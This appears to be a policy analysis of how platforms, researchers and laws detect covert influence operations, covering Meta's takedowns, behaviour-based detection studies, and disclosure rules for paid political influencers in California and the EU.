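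In March 2026 Meta described how it handled an Iranian network aimed mainly at Americans. The operation had started on X in 2024, and its members had begun building a presence on Instagram. Although they used clean devices and proxies, Meta's investigators found signals that led to people in Iran. The investigators mapped the rest of the network by combining traces of its infrastructure with behaviour patterns the accounts shared. Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, 8 Facebook accounts and 2 Pages.

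The network had two tiers. "Creators", who included a supposed American political scientist and an Albanian cartoonist, had detailed life stories. They often reshared posts by real, prominent pro-Palestinian voices and tagged the authors in the hope of a response. "Amplifiers" had less detailed identities and liked and commented on what the creators posted. The reshared posts were genuine, but investigators could detect the pattern in how the two tiers divided the work.

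Meta also removed a Russian network of 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that targeted people in Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The network mostly promoted genuine articles and channels that already shared its views, along with some opinion pieces under false bylines. It is probably the network behind "No Bell", since Meta passed its findings to OpenAI. Meta does not say how it detected the network, but the case shows that a platform can remove an operation built largely on other people's journalism.

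Payments are another sign of coordination, though an ambiguous one. The operators of the "International Burke Institute", supposedly an Israeli think tank, paid for ads in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. A Chinese network posing as Taiwanese volunteers paid in Hong Kong dollars, Chinese yuan and Taiwanese dollars. Meta thinks the mixture was probably meant to make the ads look legitimate.

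Some of the evidence resembles what academics look for. The Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed its dormant Pages all at once, just before its campaign. In a pro-Ukrainian network that Meta traced to a Ukrainian living in Bulgaria, one group of accounts posted identical messages in such quick succession that Meta suspected a script.

#### Attribution and return

Identifying a network's operators can take much longer than finding the network. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) records that the company updated its attribution of "Endless Mayfly", a persistent operation, in 2025 to name Iran's International Union of Virtual Media. Links to older cases help identify operators. In its August 2026 report, Meta connected one Russian network to people it had previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the organisation behind the Reddit trolls.

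Operators usually try again after their accounts are removed. Meta's *Q4 2024 Adversarial threat report* describes an ongoing search, partly automated and partly manual, for accounts connected to earlier networks. After Meta removed the Iranian network aimed at Americans, the operators soon returned but no longer built elaborate characters. Some accounts mostly commented on protests inside Iran. Others posed as Americans and stayed almost silent, perhaps held in reserve. Automated systems caught some of the new accounts, and investigators removed the rest.

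Doppelganger has gone through the same process over several years. Its ads have become so repetitive that Meta's systems typically block them before anyone sees them. In January 2026 the ads stopped for more than a month, then returned with Hungary as a new target. Meanwhile, its operators set up smaller campaigns that used other methods. Detecting an operation's habits pushes it to adopt new ones, which defenders then have to learn to recognise.

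### Meta's assessment of its own methods

In 2025 Meta judged that AI was making influence operations cheaper and more efficient, but that behavioural and technical defences remained robust. In August 2026 every network it reported used AI in some form, and it concluded that its assessment still held. It said it had identified the networks through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis, and that these are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI".

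The argument is plausible because *TeleTwin* shows that AI can remove repeated wording, and an operator can avoid synchronised posting and shared links without AI. But rewording a post doesn't hide a shared device or a history of removed accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis used public data and could not test for such traces, so their results and Meta's can both be right.

Meta is nevertheless grading its own work, and its reports contain some evidence that points the other way:

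- It found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information, and its inquiry into a Pakistani military network began with a tip from another company. Behavioural signals confirmed these networks, but something else brought them to Meta's attention.
- It removed 727 accounts in late 2025 from an operation aimed at Azerbaijan that had been active since 2022.
- It had already reported on Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator, in August 2024. A network that it attributes to Ruposters began work in early 2025, and 238,000 accounts followed its Pages by the time Meta removed it.

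Meta's figures for fake accounts have a similar weakness. Meta told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts in a year and found over 99% of them before any user reported them, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Most were probably crude accounts that its systems blocked within minutes. The percentage also leaves out fake accounts that neither Meta nor its users noticed.

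Meta does not expect its advantage to last indefinitely. It points to AI agents that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, though it had not yet seen influence operators use them extensively. An agent could make each account reply to strangers as often as ordinary users do, removing one of the main differences between the Reddit trolls and everyone else.

Outsiders cannot check the assessment with what Meta publishes. Meta lets vetted researchers study an archive of public content from networks it removed, but the archive does not include networks it missed. A better test, similar to the one on Telegram data, would be to let an independent team run a disguised network with harmless content on Meta's platforms. Meta could then publish how many of the accounts its investigators found and how long they took.

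## Does behaviour-based detection catch real people with real accounts?

Behavioural signals can expose real people when their accounts have something traceable in common, such as a link, an advert or a device. Meta caught the African freelancers this way. If each person makes their own posts on their own phone, most of those signals disappear, and what is left looks like ordinary political opinion.

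### Coordination and inauthenticity

Coordination and inauthenticity can each occur without the other. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) gives activists as an example of authentic coordination. A person with bad intentions who runs a single fake account is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* lists boycotts, protests and emergency messages from public institutions as other legitimate forms of coordination.

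Meta's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) covers only behaviour that is both coordinated and inauthentic. In September 2021 Facebook also defined "coordinated social harm", which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its other rules and cause harm. Creators who take a hidden sponsor's money but break no other rule would fall under neither rule. TikTok's 2023 definition of covert influence operations comes closer, because its examples include posting for a foreign entity without proper disclosure, but TikTok would first have to learn that the foreign entity was involved.

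The survey also quotes a 1988 definition of coordination as the extra information processing that several people must do to pursue goals together, and that one person pursuing the same goals would not need. For a sponsor with ten creators, this means writing a brief, agreeing contracts, approving drafts and sending money. All of that can happen in emails, calls and bank transfers, so YouTube or X may see only the finished posts.

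Tenet Media's commentators coordinated openly, on one channel under one brand, but the source of the money was hidden. Alex Kantrowitz wrote in TheWrap, in the week of the indictment, that operations like this are difficult or impossible for platforms to detect because recruitment, payment and editorial direction happen behind the scenes. YouTube removed the channel only after the indictment. RT employees allegedly obtained access to post videos to the channel directly, and odd-looking logins might have given YouTube an earlier clue, but nothing public shows whether it noticed any.

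### Ten creators and one brief

Suppose 50 commentators cover American politics, and each makes one video on each of 20 of the season's 50 news subjects. A sponsor secretly pays ten of them to include the same two subjects and sends them the same brief. Each creator films a new video, writes a new title and chooses when to post it.

No two creators have shared the same link, reposted the same post or used the same footage, so the similarity scores for links, reposts and copied text are all zero, as they would be if no one had paid them.

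A method that compares subjects would have slightly more evidence to use. If the unpaid commentators choose their subjects at random, two of them will share eight on average, for a cosine similarity of 8/20, or 0.40. Two paid commentators will share 8.75 on average, or 0.44. But about 38% of the other pairs will share at least nine subjects and score 0.45 or more. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, about 25 will share 12 subjects or more, and only two of those will be pairs of paid commentators.

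An investigator who already had the ten names would notice that all ten had covered both subjects, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Without the names, the investigator would face about 10 billion possible groups of ten among the 50 people. Real commentators with similar politics also cover similar subjects, which makes the paid pairs even harder to spot.

A careless sponsor could still expose the group. If the brief concerned a subject nobody else was covering, such as a little-known Russian official, ten videos about him in a fortnight would stand out. Videos in which the creators read out the brief word for word would also stand out. A sponsor is safest asking for more of what the creators and their rivals already discuss.

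### Accounts that change their habits

Detection can also look at one account over time. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested whether the way an account's habits change can reveal that it is automated or part of an operation. They published the study in March 2026. Their method has five steps:

1. Write the account's history as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a retweet, p for a reply and a dot for a long pause. Write a second string for what the posts contained, such as text, links, hashtags, images or mentions.
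2. Cut both strings into segments. In the version that worked best on influence operations, a new segment begins after a long pause, so each segment is one session of use.
3. Measure how much each session differs from the one before, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Count how many of these differences fall into each tenth of the scale. Doing this for both strings gives 20 numbers that describe the account.
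5. Find the labelled accounts with the most similar numbers, and give the new account the label that most of them have.

A simplified example shows how the third step works. If an account makes two posts and one retweet in one session, then one post and two retweets in the next, the cosine similarity between the two sets of counts is 0.8, so the difference is 0.2. If the account only replies in its third session, the difference from the second is 1. In the human accounts that Ariyarathne and colleagues examined, the differences clustered between 0.1 and 0.3. Some bots hardly changed, and others changed drastically, perhaps because their owners had repurposed them.

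On the influence operations, the best results came from measuring difference with a file-compression program instead:

NCD = (C(s₁s₂) − min{C(s₁), C(s₂)}) / max{C(s₁), C(s₂)}

C(s₁) and C(s₂) are the compressed sizes of the two sessions, and C(s₁s₂) is the compressed size of the two joined. A repeated pattern takes little extra space. If each session compresses to 40 bytes and the pair to 44, the difference is 0.1. If the pair needs 78 bytes, it is 0.95. Unlike simple counts, this measure depends on the order of the actions.

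Ariyarathne and colleagues tested the method on 32 campaigns that Twitter had identified as information operations, and on a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write posts, including cryptocurrency scams. They compared it with three existing methods, which look for accounts that post at the same times, use the same hashtags or retweet the same posts. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. Venezuela_4 and Uganda_2 are two of the 32 campaigns.

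| Method | Average of 32 campaigns | ChatGPT botnet | Venezuela_4 | Uganda_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Synchronised posting | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Shared retweets | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The behaviour-change method did best on average and in 24 of the 32 campaigns. The shared-retweets method was nearly perfect on some campaigns and useless on others, including nine where it scored zero.

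#### Venezuela and Uganda

In Venezuela_4 and Uganda_2, the operation's accounts were hard to tell from ordinary ones by how their actions changed from session to session. Ariyarathne and colleagues take this as a sign of how difficult detection can be, especially when campaigns "employ actual humans". For the point about humans, they cite a 2018 study of paid troll accounts in the Philippines, but they give no evidence about who ran the Venezuelan or Ugandan accounts.

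The difficulty was also only partial. The content of the Venezuelan accounts' posts did change in a distinctive way, and the classifier, which uses both kinds of change, scored 0.87 on each campaign. The simple retweet method did better, so accounts within each group must have retweeted many of the same posts. If real people were running these accounts, their ordinary posting rhythm did not hide them, because they were boosting the same material. The ten creators in the example above would not be doing that.

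#### What the test leaves out

The researchers classified each account by comparing it with all the other accounts in the same campaign's data, whose labels they already knew. The test therefore shows how well the method finds the remaining members of a known operation. The method may do worse on a new operation, because accounts within a campaign changed in similar ways but campaigns differed from one another.

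Other choices probably inflated the scores too. The data for each campaign had equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts, and the researchers reported the best result from ten versions of the classifier. Most of the ordinary accounts had also posted irregularly during the study periods, which may have made them easier to tell apart from active operation accounts.

A more basic problem with paid creators is that their behaviour may not change much. Tenet's commentators were making political videos before they were paid and kept making them afterwards. A freelance social media manager is a better target for detection, because an account that has promoted shops for three years might suddenly start posting about French troops in the Sahel. But an honest change of client could cause a similar shift.

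### Genuine movements as false alarms

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested whether a classifier could distinguish coordination in Twitter disinformation campaigns from coordination in legitimate Twitter communities. They built a coordination network for each day of a group's activity and trained the classifier on statistics describing the networks.

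When the classifier had already seen earlier activity from the same campaigns, its F1 score was 0.98. On unfamiliar activity it fell to 0.71, mainly because of false positives. A score of 0.71 can come from different mixes of errors. For example, in a test with 100 networks from campaigns and 100 from legitimate communities, a classifier that caught 95 of the campaign networks and had an F1 score of 0.71 for campaigns would also have flagged about 73 of the legitimate ones. Vargas and colleagues called the result promising but advised against using the method at scale without more work.

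A classifier can confuse authentic with inauthentic coordination because both can produce similar posting patterns. If a trade union asks 500 members to post the same hashtag at noon, they will produce a burst of matching posts from accounts that seldom post together. A sponsor with 500 fake accounts would produce much the same burst. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

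Similarity networks are a reasonable way to produce leads for an analyst, but a platform that removed every cluster would silence organised citizens along with operations. The network that Pacheco and colleagues built, for example, picked out supporters of gun control among others. Removals could also affect some groups more than others. In the Telegram experiment, the detector that compares meaning flagged pro-Iranian channels but no Israeli ones.

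Operations also mix with genuine groups on purpose. In 2025 Meta removed a network that it traced to a person in Poland, who ran fake accounts with left-wing, right-wing and history-loving identities. Each posted in civic groups that suited its supposed views. Innocent members who reposted this material would have had links in common with the fake accounts. In its report on the network, Meta announced that it was changing its rules, partly so that authentic communities, Pages and Groups can stay on its services when an operation targets, manages or takes them over. The change suggests that Meta had sometimes removed such communities under its earlier rules.

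### Training on what platforms already caught

A classifier needs examples of known operations, and researchers get nearly all of them from the platforms. The 32 campaigns in the behaviour-change study came from Twitter's disclosures, and the 99 trolls that Schneider and colleagues studied came from a Reddit transparency report. According to the survey of detection methods, Reddit disclosed only a few campaigns, and it is unclear whether these were all the ones it had found.

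A classifier trained and tested on the operations a platform has caught can score well while missing a whole type of operation. Suppose 100 operations are running, 50 through fake accounts and 50 through paid real people. The platform catches 35 of those with fake accounts and 2 of those with paid people, and researchers train a classifier on these 37. If the classifier finds 90% of operations with fake accounts and none with paid people, it will find about 85% of the operations on the platform's list but only 45% of all 100.

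Nobody can correct the figure without knowing how many paid operations the platform missed. Invented operations, like those in the Telegram experiment, avoid this problem. To test detection of paid creators, researchers would have to recruit real creators, with their consent, give them a harmless brief, and see whether any detector distinguished them from unpaid creators.

### How investigators found the operations

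Behavioural detection can also be judged by what first exposed the operations that are now public. The table lists cases described earlier that have some account of how they were discovered.

| Operation | Who posted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Larger African campaign | Real freelancers | Meta's own investigation, with help from French government research |
| "Allô Afrique" and "Derniere Minute" | A freelancer in Cameroon | Meta's own investigation |
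| Israeli for-hire network | Automated fake accounts | Meta's own investigation |
| Iranian network aimed at Americans (March 2026) | Invented people | Meta's automated systems and investigators |
| "International Burke Institute" | Invented experts | OpenAI told Meta |
| "No Bell" | Invented scholar and news Pages | Meta told OpenAI |
| Pakistani military network | Invented local people | Another company told Meta |
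| Fake Moldovan research institute | Disguised accounts | The think tank GLOBSEC exposed the institute |
| Tenet Media | Real commentators | US indictment |
| Moldovan posting network | Paid recruits | Undercover reporters for the BBC and ZdG |
| Israel's "Esther Project" | Real influencers | The contractor's legal filings |
| Meme accounts in California | Apparently real account holders | Complaints and press reports |

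Six of these cases involved real people, and Meta's investigators found two of those cases. In both, the freelancers had built Pages that posed as independent news outlets. The other four came to light through prosecutors, undercover reporters, compulsory filings, or complaints and press coverage. The table omits operations that nobody exposed, so it is not a fair sample, and "Meta's own investigation" may cover leads that Meta did not mention. The cases still fit the view that paid speakers who do not disguise themselves mostly come to light when somebody sees the payments or the instructions.

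Meta acknowledged in its March 2026 report that its efforts are "limited by our visibility into the problem" on its own services, and that governments can investigate and prosecute in ways a company cannot.

Google discloses much less about each case. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) has 91 entries, most of them on groups of YouTube channels. Google credits a lead from Meta in four entries and refers only to its own investigation in the rest, without saying what started it. In the April and May entries of its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026), Google credits one lead from Meta and two from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American research group. Five of these seven leads led Google to block websites from its news products. Outside help may matter more for websites, since Google does not run them and cannot see who logs in.

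#### When content gave operators away

Behaviour and content are harder to separate in practice than the three-part scheme of actors, behaviour and content suggests. The African freelancers ran undeclared political adverts and returned through fake accounts, which were behavioural signals, but the evidence that they shared a source was partly textual. Their matching adverts, often published within two days of each other, used the same misspellings to get past one kind of content check. Those misspellings helped investigators link the accounts.

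Content can also help detect accounts with little behaviour to analyse. The 575,000 dormant accounts that Meta found in Pakistan had almost no activity for a classifier to examine. According to Meta, a program had apparently generated their Hindi names in combinations that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. Meta used the names and registration signals to identify the accounts before anyone could use them.

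Outsiders can find some traces of this kind on websites. Meta's account of "Endless Mayfly", a long-running Iranian operation, describes a group of sites with recycled analytics tags, the same plug-ins and similar page footers. Public searches showed that this combination was very rare and led to an Iranian web designer who had run a core part of the operation nearly ten years earlier. In early 2024 many of the sites moved to new servers at the same time, apparently to hide their history, but this made the connection between them more obvious.

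These methods don't depend on whether AI made the content, so they work equally well on human and machine writing. But they need something that repeats. If ten creators used ten different scripts, investigators would have no odd spelling to match, and there would be no reason for the creators' own websites to share code.

### What outside researchers can see

The academic evidence on behaviour-based detection relies heavily on old data. Ariyarathne and colleagues use Twitter data from before the platform became X in 2023. The Reddit study's data end in 2018, and the study of coordinated accounts in British politics covers the 2019 election. The one experiment from 2025 used data from Telegram, where anyone can read public channels.

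Access to platform data has narrowed since those data were collected. In 2023, Twitter ended free access to its data interface and Reddit began charging heavy users. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram, and it now offers approved researchers the Meta Content Library instead. Schneider and colleagues observe that data on who follows whom have also become harder to get. Researchers are left mostly with public posts, comments and timestamps, so the team tried to identify trolls from those alone.

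Platforms' own summaries cannot fill the gap. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 says the company removed one CIB network that targeted countries in the European Economic Area. Google listed dozens of operations in its bulletin in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The two companies count different things on different services, so the difference does not show that Meta missed operations, though outsiders cannot rule that out.

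The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two legal routes to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One covers public data. The other lets a national regulator vet a research project and then require the platform to provide internal data. The detailed rules for internal data took effect in October 2025, so 2026 is the first full year researchers can use them. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

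With a platform's internal data, a vetted team might learn things that public posts don't show, such as whether supposedly separate accounts used the same device or whether one card paid for their adverts. It could also measure how often the platform's detectors flag genuine campaign groups. But platforms can ask a regulator to amend a data request that would expose confidential information or weaken security, and they seem likely to object to sharing the signals they use to catch influence operations.

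The law also limits researchers to studying risks within the EU. A study of the freelancers in France and Spain would probably qualify, since part of their audience was French. The larger African campaign had more than three times as many followers, but it was aimed at people in Mali, Nigeria, Angola and other countries outside the EU, so researchers would have a much weaker claim to Meta's internal records on it. Researchers studying either campaign would not get the sponsor's instructions from Meta, which thinks the larger campaign's freelancers received theirs outside its platforms.

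## Would rules on AI labels, paid messages and account ownership close the gap?

Researchers cannot get a sponsor's instructions from Meta, but a law can require the sponsor, or the people it pays, to disclose the arrangement, and some places have such laws. Much recent legislation on online deception, including part of the European Union's AI Act, concerns AI instead.

### Marks and labels under the AI Act

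Article 50 of the act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, must mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the mark. Deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The fine for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

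A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in June 2026, gives companies a recognised way to comply. According to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry, most content needs two layers of marking under the code, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Free-form text needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified users such as regulators, journalists and researchers. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work with one another's, so investigators should not have to try each company's detector in turn.

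The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Chinese influence teams had reportedly tried both companies' open-weight models on their own machines.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty to mark AI content concerns how the content was made, not who made it. The Commission bases this on data protection law and adds that providers should not process information about the creator to mark or detect content. Providers also don't have to record a file's full history. The guidelines do not bind courts, but regulators will probably follow them.

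The table applies the guidelines and the Code to activities like those in the operations described earlier, assuming each reached people in the EU after 2 August 2026.

| What the operation does | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Boosts a genuine Reuters article | No | No |
| Pays a commentator to film his own video | No | No |
| Posts a 20-token comment that AI wrote | Not under the Code | Possibly, if it gives an opinion on public affairs |
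| Invents a campaigner with an AI-generated face and videos | Yes | Yes, as a deepfake |
| Places a long AI-written article with a newspaper whose editor checks it | Yes | No |

The act helps most against invented campaigners. A deepfake must resemble an "existing" person, but the guidelines interpret "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist. "Ani", a young woman whom Russian operators apparently invented for an audience of Armenians in Germany and elsewhere, would therefore have needed a label.

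It does not cover curation, because the guidelines exclude systems that only select or rank existing content. They also exclude an AI agent's actions, such as a browser action, if the action contains no generated content for people to see. The commercial service that used Claude to decide which posts its personas should like might have been covered for its comments, but not for its likes.

#### The editor's exemption

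AI-written text on public affairs needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer has to at least check the facts, and a spelling check or quick approval does not count. The exemption lapses if AI changes the substance of the text after the editor has approved it. The publisher should also disclose the identity and contact details of the person, organisation or function responsible.

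Suppose a European newspaper had accepted one of the articles by the invented scholar Manuel Godsin, and an editor had checked its facts and approved it. Readers would have seen no AI label. They could have found out which editor was responsible, but not who had commissioned the article. The exemption from labelling might still have helped, because the guidelines count "ensuring the trustworthiness of sources" as part of editorial control, and an editor who took that seriously might have tried to verify Godsin's doctorate. Against this kind of operation, that check would be more useful than an AI label.

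#### Who has to comply

A company that commissions an advertising agency, and does not control whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer, so the duty to label falls on the agency. Individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media are exempt, but anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. The Moldovan recruits were paid monthly, so they would probably have to label a deepfake that an unpaid supporter of the same party could post without a label. A regulator could enforce the recruits' duty only after finding out that they were paid.

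The law covers operators outside the EU if they intend their content for people inside it. But a regulator can fine OpenAI for failing to mark its output much more easily than it can fine a contractor in St Petersburg for failing to label a post. An operator who builds a system on an open-weight model may also count as the provider, which would make the operator responsible for marking its own output.

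Article 50 burdens anonymous speakers relatively little, since the marks should not identify them. Under the Code, a company must also delete whatever people submit to its detector as soon as the check is finished. An exiled writer who uses AI to draft articles must either label them or publish a contact for whoever takes editorial responsibility, though naming a function, such as "the editor", is enough. The guidelines list AI translations among the minor alterations that need no mark, but Claude's translations carry its watermark anyway, including translations of a dissident's own writing.

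#### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act, which the state postponed to 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio but not text. AI providers with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden record naming the provider and must offer a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks, so California's law may do more about labels that are lost at upload.

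China has required visible labels and metadata on AI-generated content since September 2025. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and label posts that contain AI content or appear to. The rules apply to services in China, but the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi published on foreign sites. The Chinese rules are also riskier for domestic critics than the European ones. A user may ask an AI service for content without the visible label, but the service must then keep a log of the request for at least six months. Because Chinese platforms require real-name registration, the authorities could trace unlabelled satire to the person who made it.

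None of these laws requires anyone to disclose who paid.

### Who paid for the Steyer posts?

A 2023 California law requires people to disclose when a state or local campaign has paid them to post about it. The 2026 race for governor tested the law, mainly because of Tom Steyer, a billionaire and former hedge fund manager who spent more than $215 million of his own money and lost.

Steyer's campaign offered creators from $10 a post to nearly half a million dollars for consulting, according to Semafor. A brief listed the policies to highlight and the voters to reach. On 15 May, The Shade Room, a gossip account with 28 million Instagram followers, promoted Steyer's criticism of a media merger and asked readers whether they backed his plan to block it. The post got more than 17,000 likes. The account added a note to the post six days after publishing it, when most of the people who would ever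 see it had probably already done so. Campaign filings showed that Steyer had paid the account $25,000.

The filings also listed the largest payment, $400,000 for Carlos Eduardo Espina, a progressive influencer with about 23 million followers on four platforms. Net Influencer, a trade publication, reports that Espina had publicly disclosed that Steyer hired him, which makes this payment one of the better disclosed ones.

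#### How the undisclosed posts came to light

Beatrice Gomberg and Kaitlyn Hennessy, two influencers who supported Steyer's rival Xavier Becerra, noticed that new accounts had suddenly begun posting similar videos praising Steyer. Gomberg told the Los Angeles Times that the accounts used the same language and talking points. The women complained to the Fair Political Practices Commission, the state's campaign finance regulator. They later compiled a 24-page report describing four tiers of support, from stars with a wide reach down to memes on more than 100 accounts.

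The women had spotted by eye the kind of similarities that the researchers' networks calculate. Unlike the researchers, they also had a law that made the missing disclosure an offence and public accounts in which to look for the payments. Some creators added disclosures after the complaints.

According to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, the regulator's inquiry at first covered a single video. Steyer's campaign had paid the creator Isaiah Washington $10,000 for it, and he had not disclosed the payment. Gomberg and Hennessy then filed a second complaint alleging many more undisclosed paid posts, including some from accounts in other countries.

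The campaign denied breaking the rules. A spokesperson told Semafor that it had instructed influencers to disclose and that the responsibility was theirs. But the campaign recruited small creators through a listing on SideShift, a marketplace for paid content, and LAist reported that the listing mentioned disclosure only after the campaign revised it. Creators who signed up before the revision may not have been told to disclose, unless they heard it some other way.

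The rest of the payments would have been hard to trace without another California rule, which makes campaigns report what their contractors pay to subcontractors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, describes one chain of payments. Steyer's campaign hired Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid UnderCurrent, the agency that represents the influencer Josh Greene. Greene received $21,500. He disclosed payment on three posts and said the campaign had not paid him for his earlier ones.

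#### A fine of $5,000

The regulator had little power over anyone who broke the 2023 law, which provided no fines. It could ask a court to order a disclosure, but according to the Associated Press' *California may fine content creators who don't disclose they were paid*, this can take months, and the election may be over by then. The Associated Press described several inquiries as still open in August, though Linzer and colleagues recorded the Steyer case as closed.

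Governor Gavin Newsom signed a tougher law on 19 September 2026. Regulators can now fine influencers up to $5,000 per violation, according to Political Wire's *Newsom Signs Influencer Disclosure Law* (2026). In August, the Associated Press reported that the bill would also let the regulator fine the political committee that paid the influencer.

The maximum fine for one undisclosed post is $5,000, which is a fifth of what The Shade Room received and 500 times the $10 that Steyer's listing first offered for a video. If a creator thinks the chance of getting caught is 10%, the expected fine is at most $500. A sponsor who wanted a post left undisclosed could add $500 to a $25,000 fee and leave the creator no worse off. A student who makes $10 videos would be foolish to take the risk. The law should therefore deter small accounts that post in bulk more than famous ones.

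Disclosures also have to remain visible on the platform. TikTok bans paid political content, and one influencer whom the former congresswoman Katie Porter paid $22,000 said that he and her campaign had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments to avoid removal. The New York Times found seven paid posts for Porter whose disclosures appeared only in a hidden section for comments that TikTok considered potentially offensive. Porter said that her campaign had complied with the law. The ban, which TikTok cannot enforce, seems to have made the payments harder to see.

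#### False accusations

The search for hidden payments also hurt at least one person who denied taking any. Steyer's campaign accused the creator Maggie Reed of making undisclosed paid posts for Becerra. Quartz (2026) reports that she denied receiving money from Becerra's campaign and filed her own complaint against Steyer's. Becerra called his support "organic", according to the Washington Examiner's *California attorney general ‘looking into’ gubernatorial candidates paying influencers for endorsements*.

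Public filings can help people in Reed's position. Steyer's campaign gave Semafor a report by Cyabra, a firm that looks for fake accounts, which alleged a coordinated campaign in Becerra's favour. Semafor checked Becerra's disclosure forms for payments to the real accounts Cyabra had named and found none. Someone else could still have paid them, but an unpaid supporter accused in a state without such forms has no comparable evidence.

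#### What a hidden sponsor would do differently

Steyer's campaign was a registered committee with a treasurer, lawyers and a legal duty to report its spending. A foreign ministry that pays creators through a fake investor reports nothing, so an investigator who suspects a post has no filing to check. If the regulator discovers the payment, the creator will be the easiest person to fine, even if the sponsor deceived the creator too.

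Hoodline (2026), relaying other outlets' reporting, describes a SideShift listing that asked creators to build an audience's trust first, with videos on issues that didn't mention Steyer. A sponsor who pays for videos about immigration or electricity bills and never intends to mention a candidate may never trigger a law about campaign payments.

### The federal gap

American law does not require influencers to tell their followers when they are paid for a post about a federal election. The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose paid posts about products, but it exempts political messages. The Federal Election Commission has considered rules for social media several times and adopted none. A few states have their own rules (two by the Associated Press's count, four by The New York Times's), but these do not cover federal races.

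A viewer can search a federal campaign's spending reports, but those often show only a consultant or an agency, because federal campaigns don't have to report payments to subcontractors. One congressional candidate in New York listed a $300 payment to Greene as "staff salary" and later said Greene had not worked for the campaign.

Some sponsors appear to be paying partly for creators not to disclose the sponsorship. A marketing agency offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money for videos about the rising cost of living. When she asked who was paying, the agency named Majority Forward, a Democratic-aligned group that does not disclose its donors. The agency's emails also said that her posts would not mention the group or carry a paid partnership label. The emails put Boyle off. Majority Forward said that they explained the federal rules and that it had followed those rules.

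Representative Mark Takano and Senator Adam Schiff have each introduced disclosure bills. Takano acknowledged that campaigns could still hide payments behind layers of vendors, so his bill might need something like California's subcontractor rule to work well.

Disclosure rules can still allow anonymous speech. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law against anonymous campaign leaflets, under which the state had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court has since upheld rules that require buyers of election advertising to identify themselves. A rule that applies only when money changes hands would not apply to an unpaid critic like McIntyre.

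### The EU's rules on political advertising

An EU regulation that has applied since October 2025 is broader than California's law. It covers messages by or for political actors, and paid messages designed to influence an election, a vote or legislation, whether or not they name a candidate. Each message must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and links to a notice with details such as the amount spent. In the three months before an election, agencies and publishers may sell political advertising services only to sponsors from the EU, with a few exceptions. Fines can reach 6% of annual income or turnover.

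Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are exempt, and so is editorial content unless a third party pays for it. As written, the rules therefore cover a commentator who takes a hidden sponsor's money to influence an election, even if the commentator believes every word.

The regulation also requires everyone who sells a service in the chain to ask who the sponsor is and keep records. This requirement might matter more than the label. A freelancer in France who runs political ads for an unknown client risks a fine for not asking, and the client has to lie to someone who will keep the answer. A sponsor in Moscow can give a false name, as Tenet Media's did, and faces little personal risk if the lie is discovered, but may lose the freelancer and leave a trail for prosecutors.

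The rules have hurt legitimate speakers. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025 rather than comply, and both called the requirements unworkable. Small parties and campaign groups lost a cheap way to reach voters. Some of the money has probably moved to influencers, whose paid posts aren't listed in a public ad library. Operators can also avoid the rules by keeping politics out of their ads, as the freelancers in France and Spain did.

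### Registering as a foreign agent

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which American prosecutors used against Tenet's alleged funders, carries the heaviest penalty of the disclosure laws discussed here, up to five years in prison for a wilful violation. An agent must register within ten days and label the material it distributes for its foreign principal.

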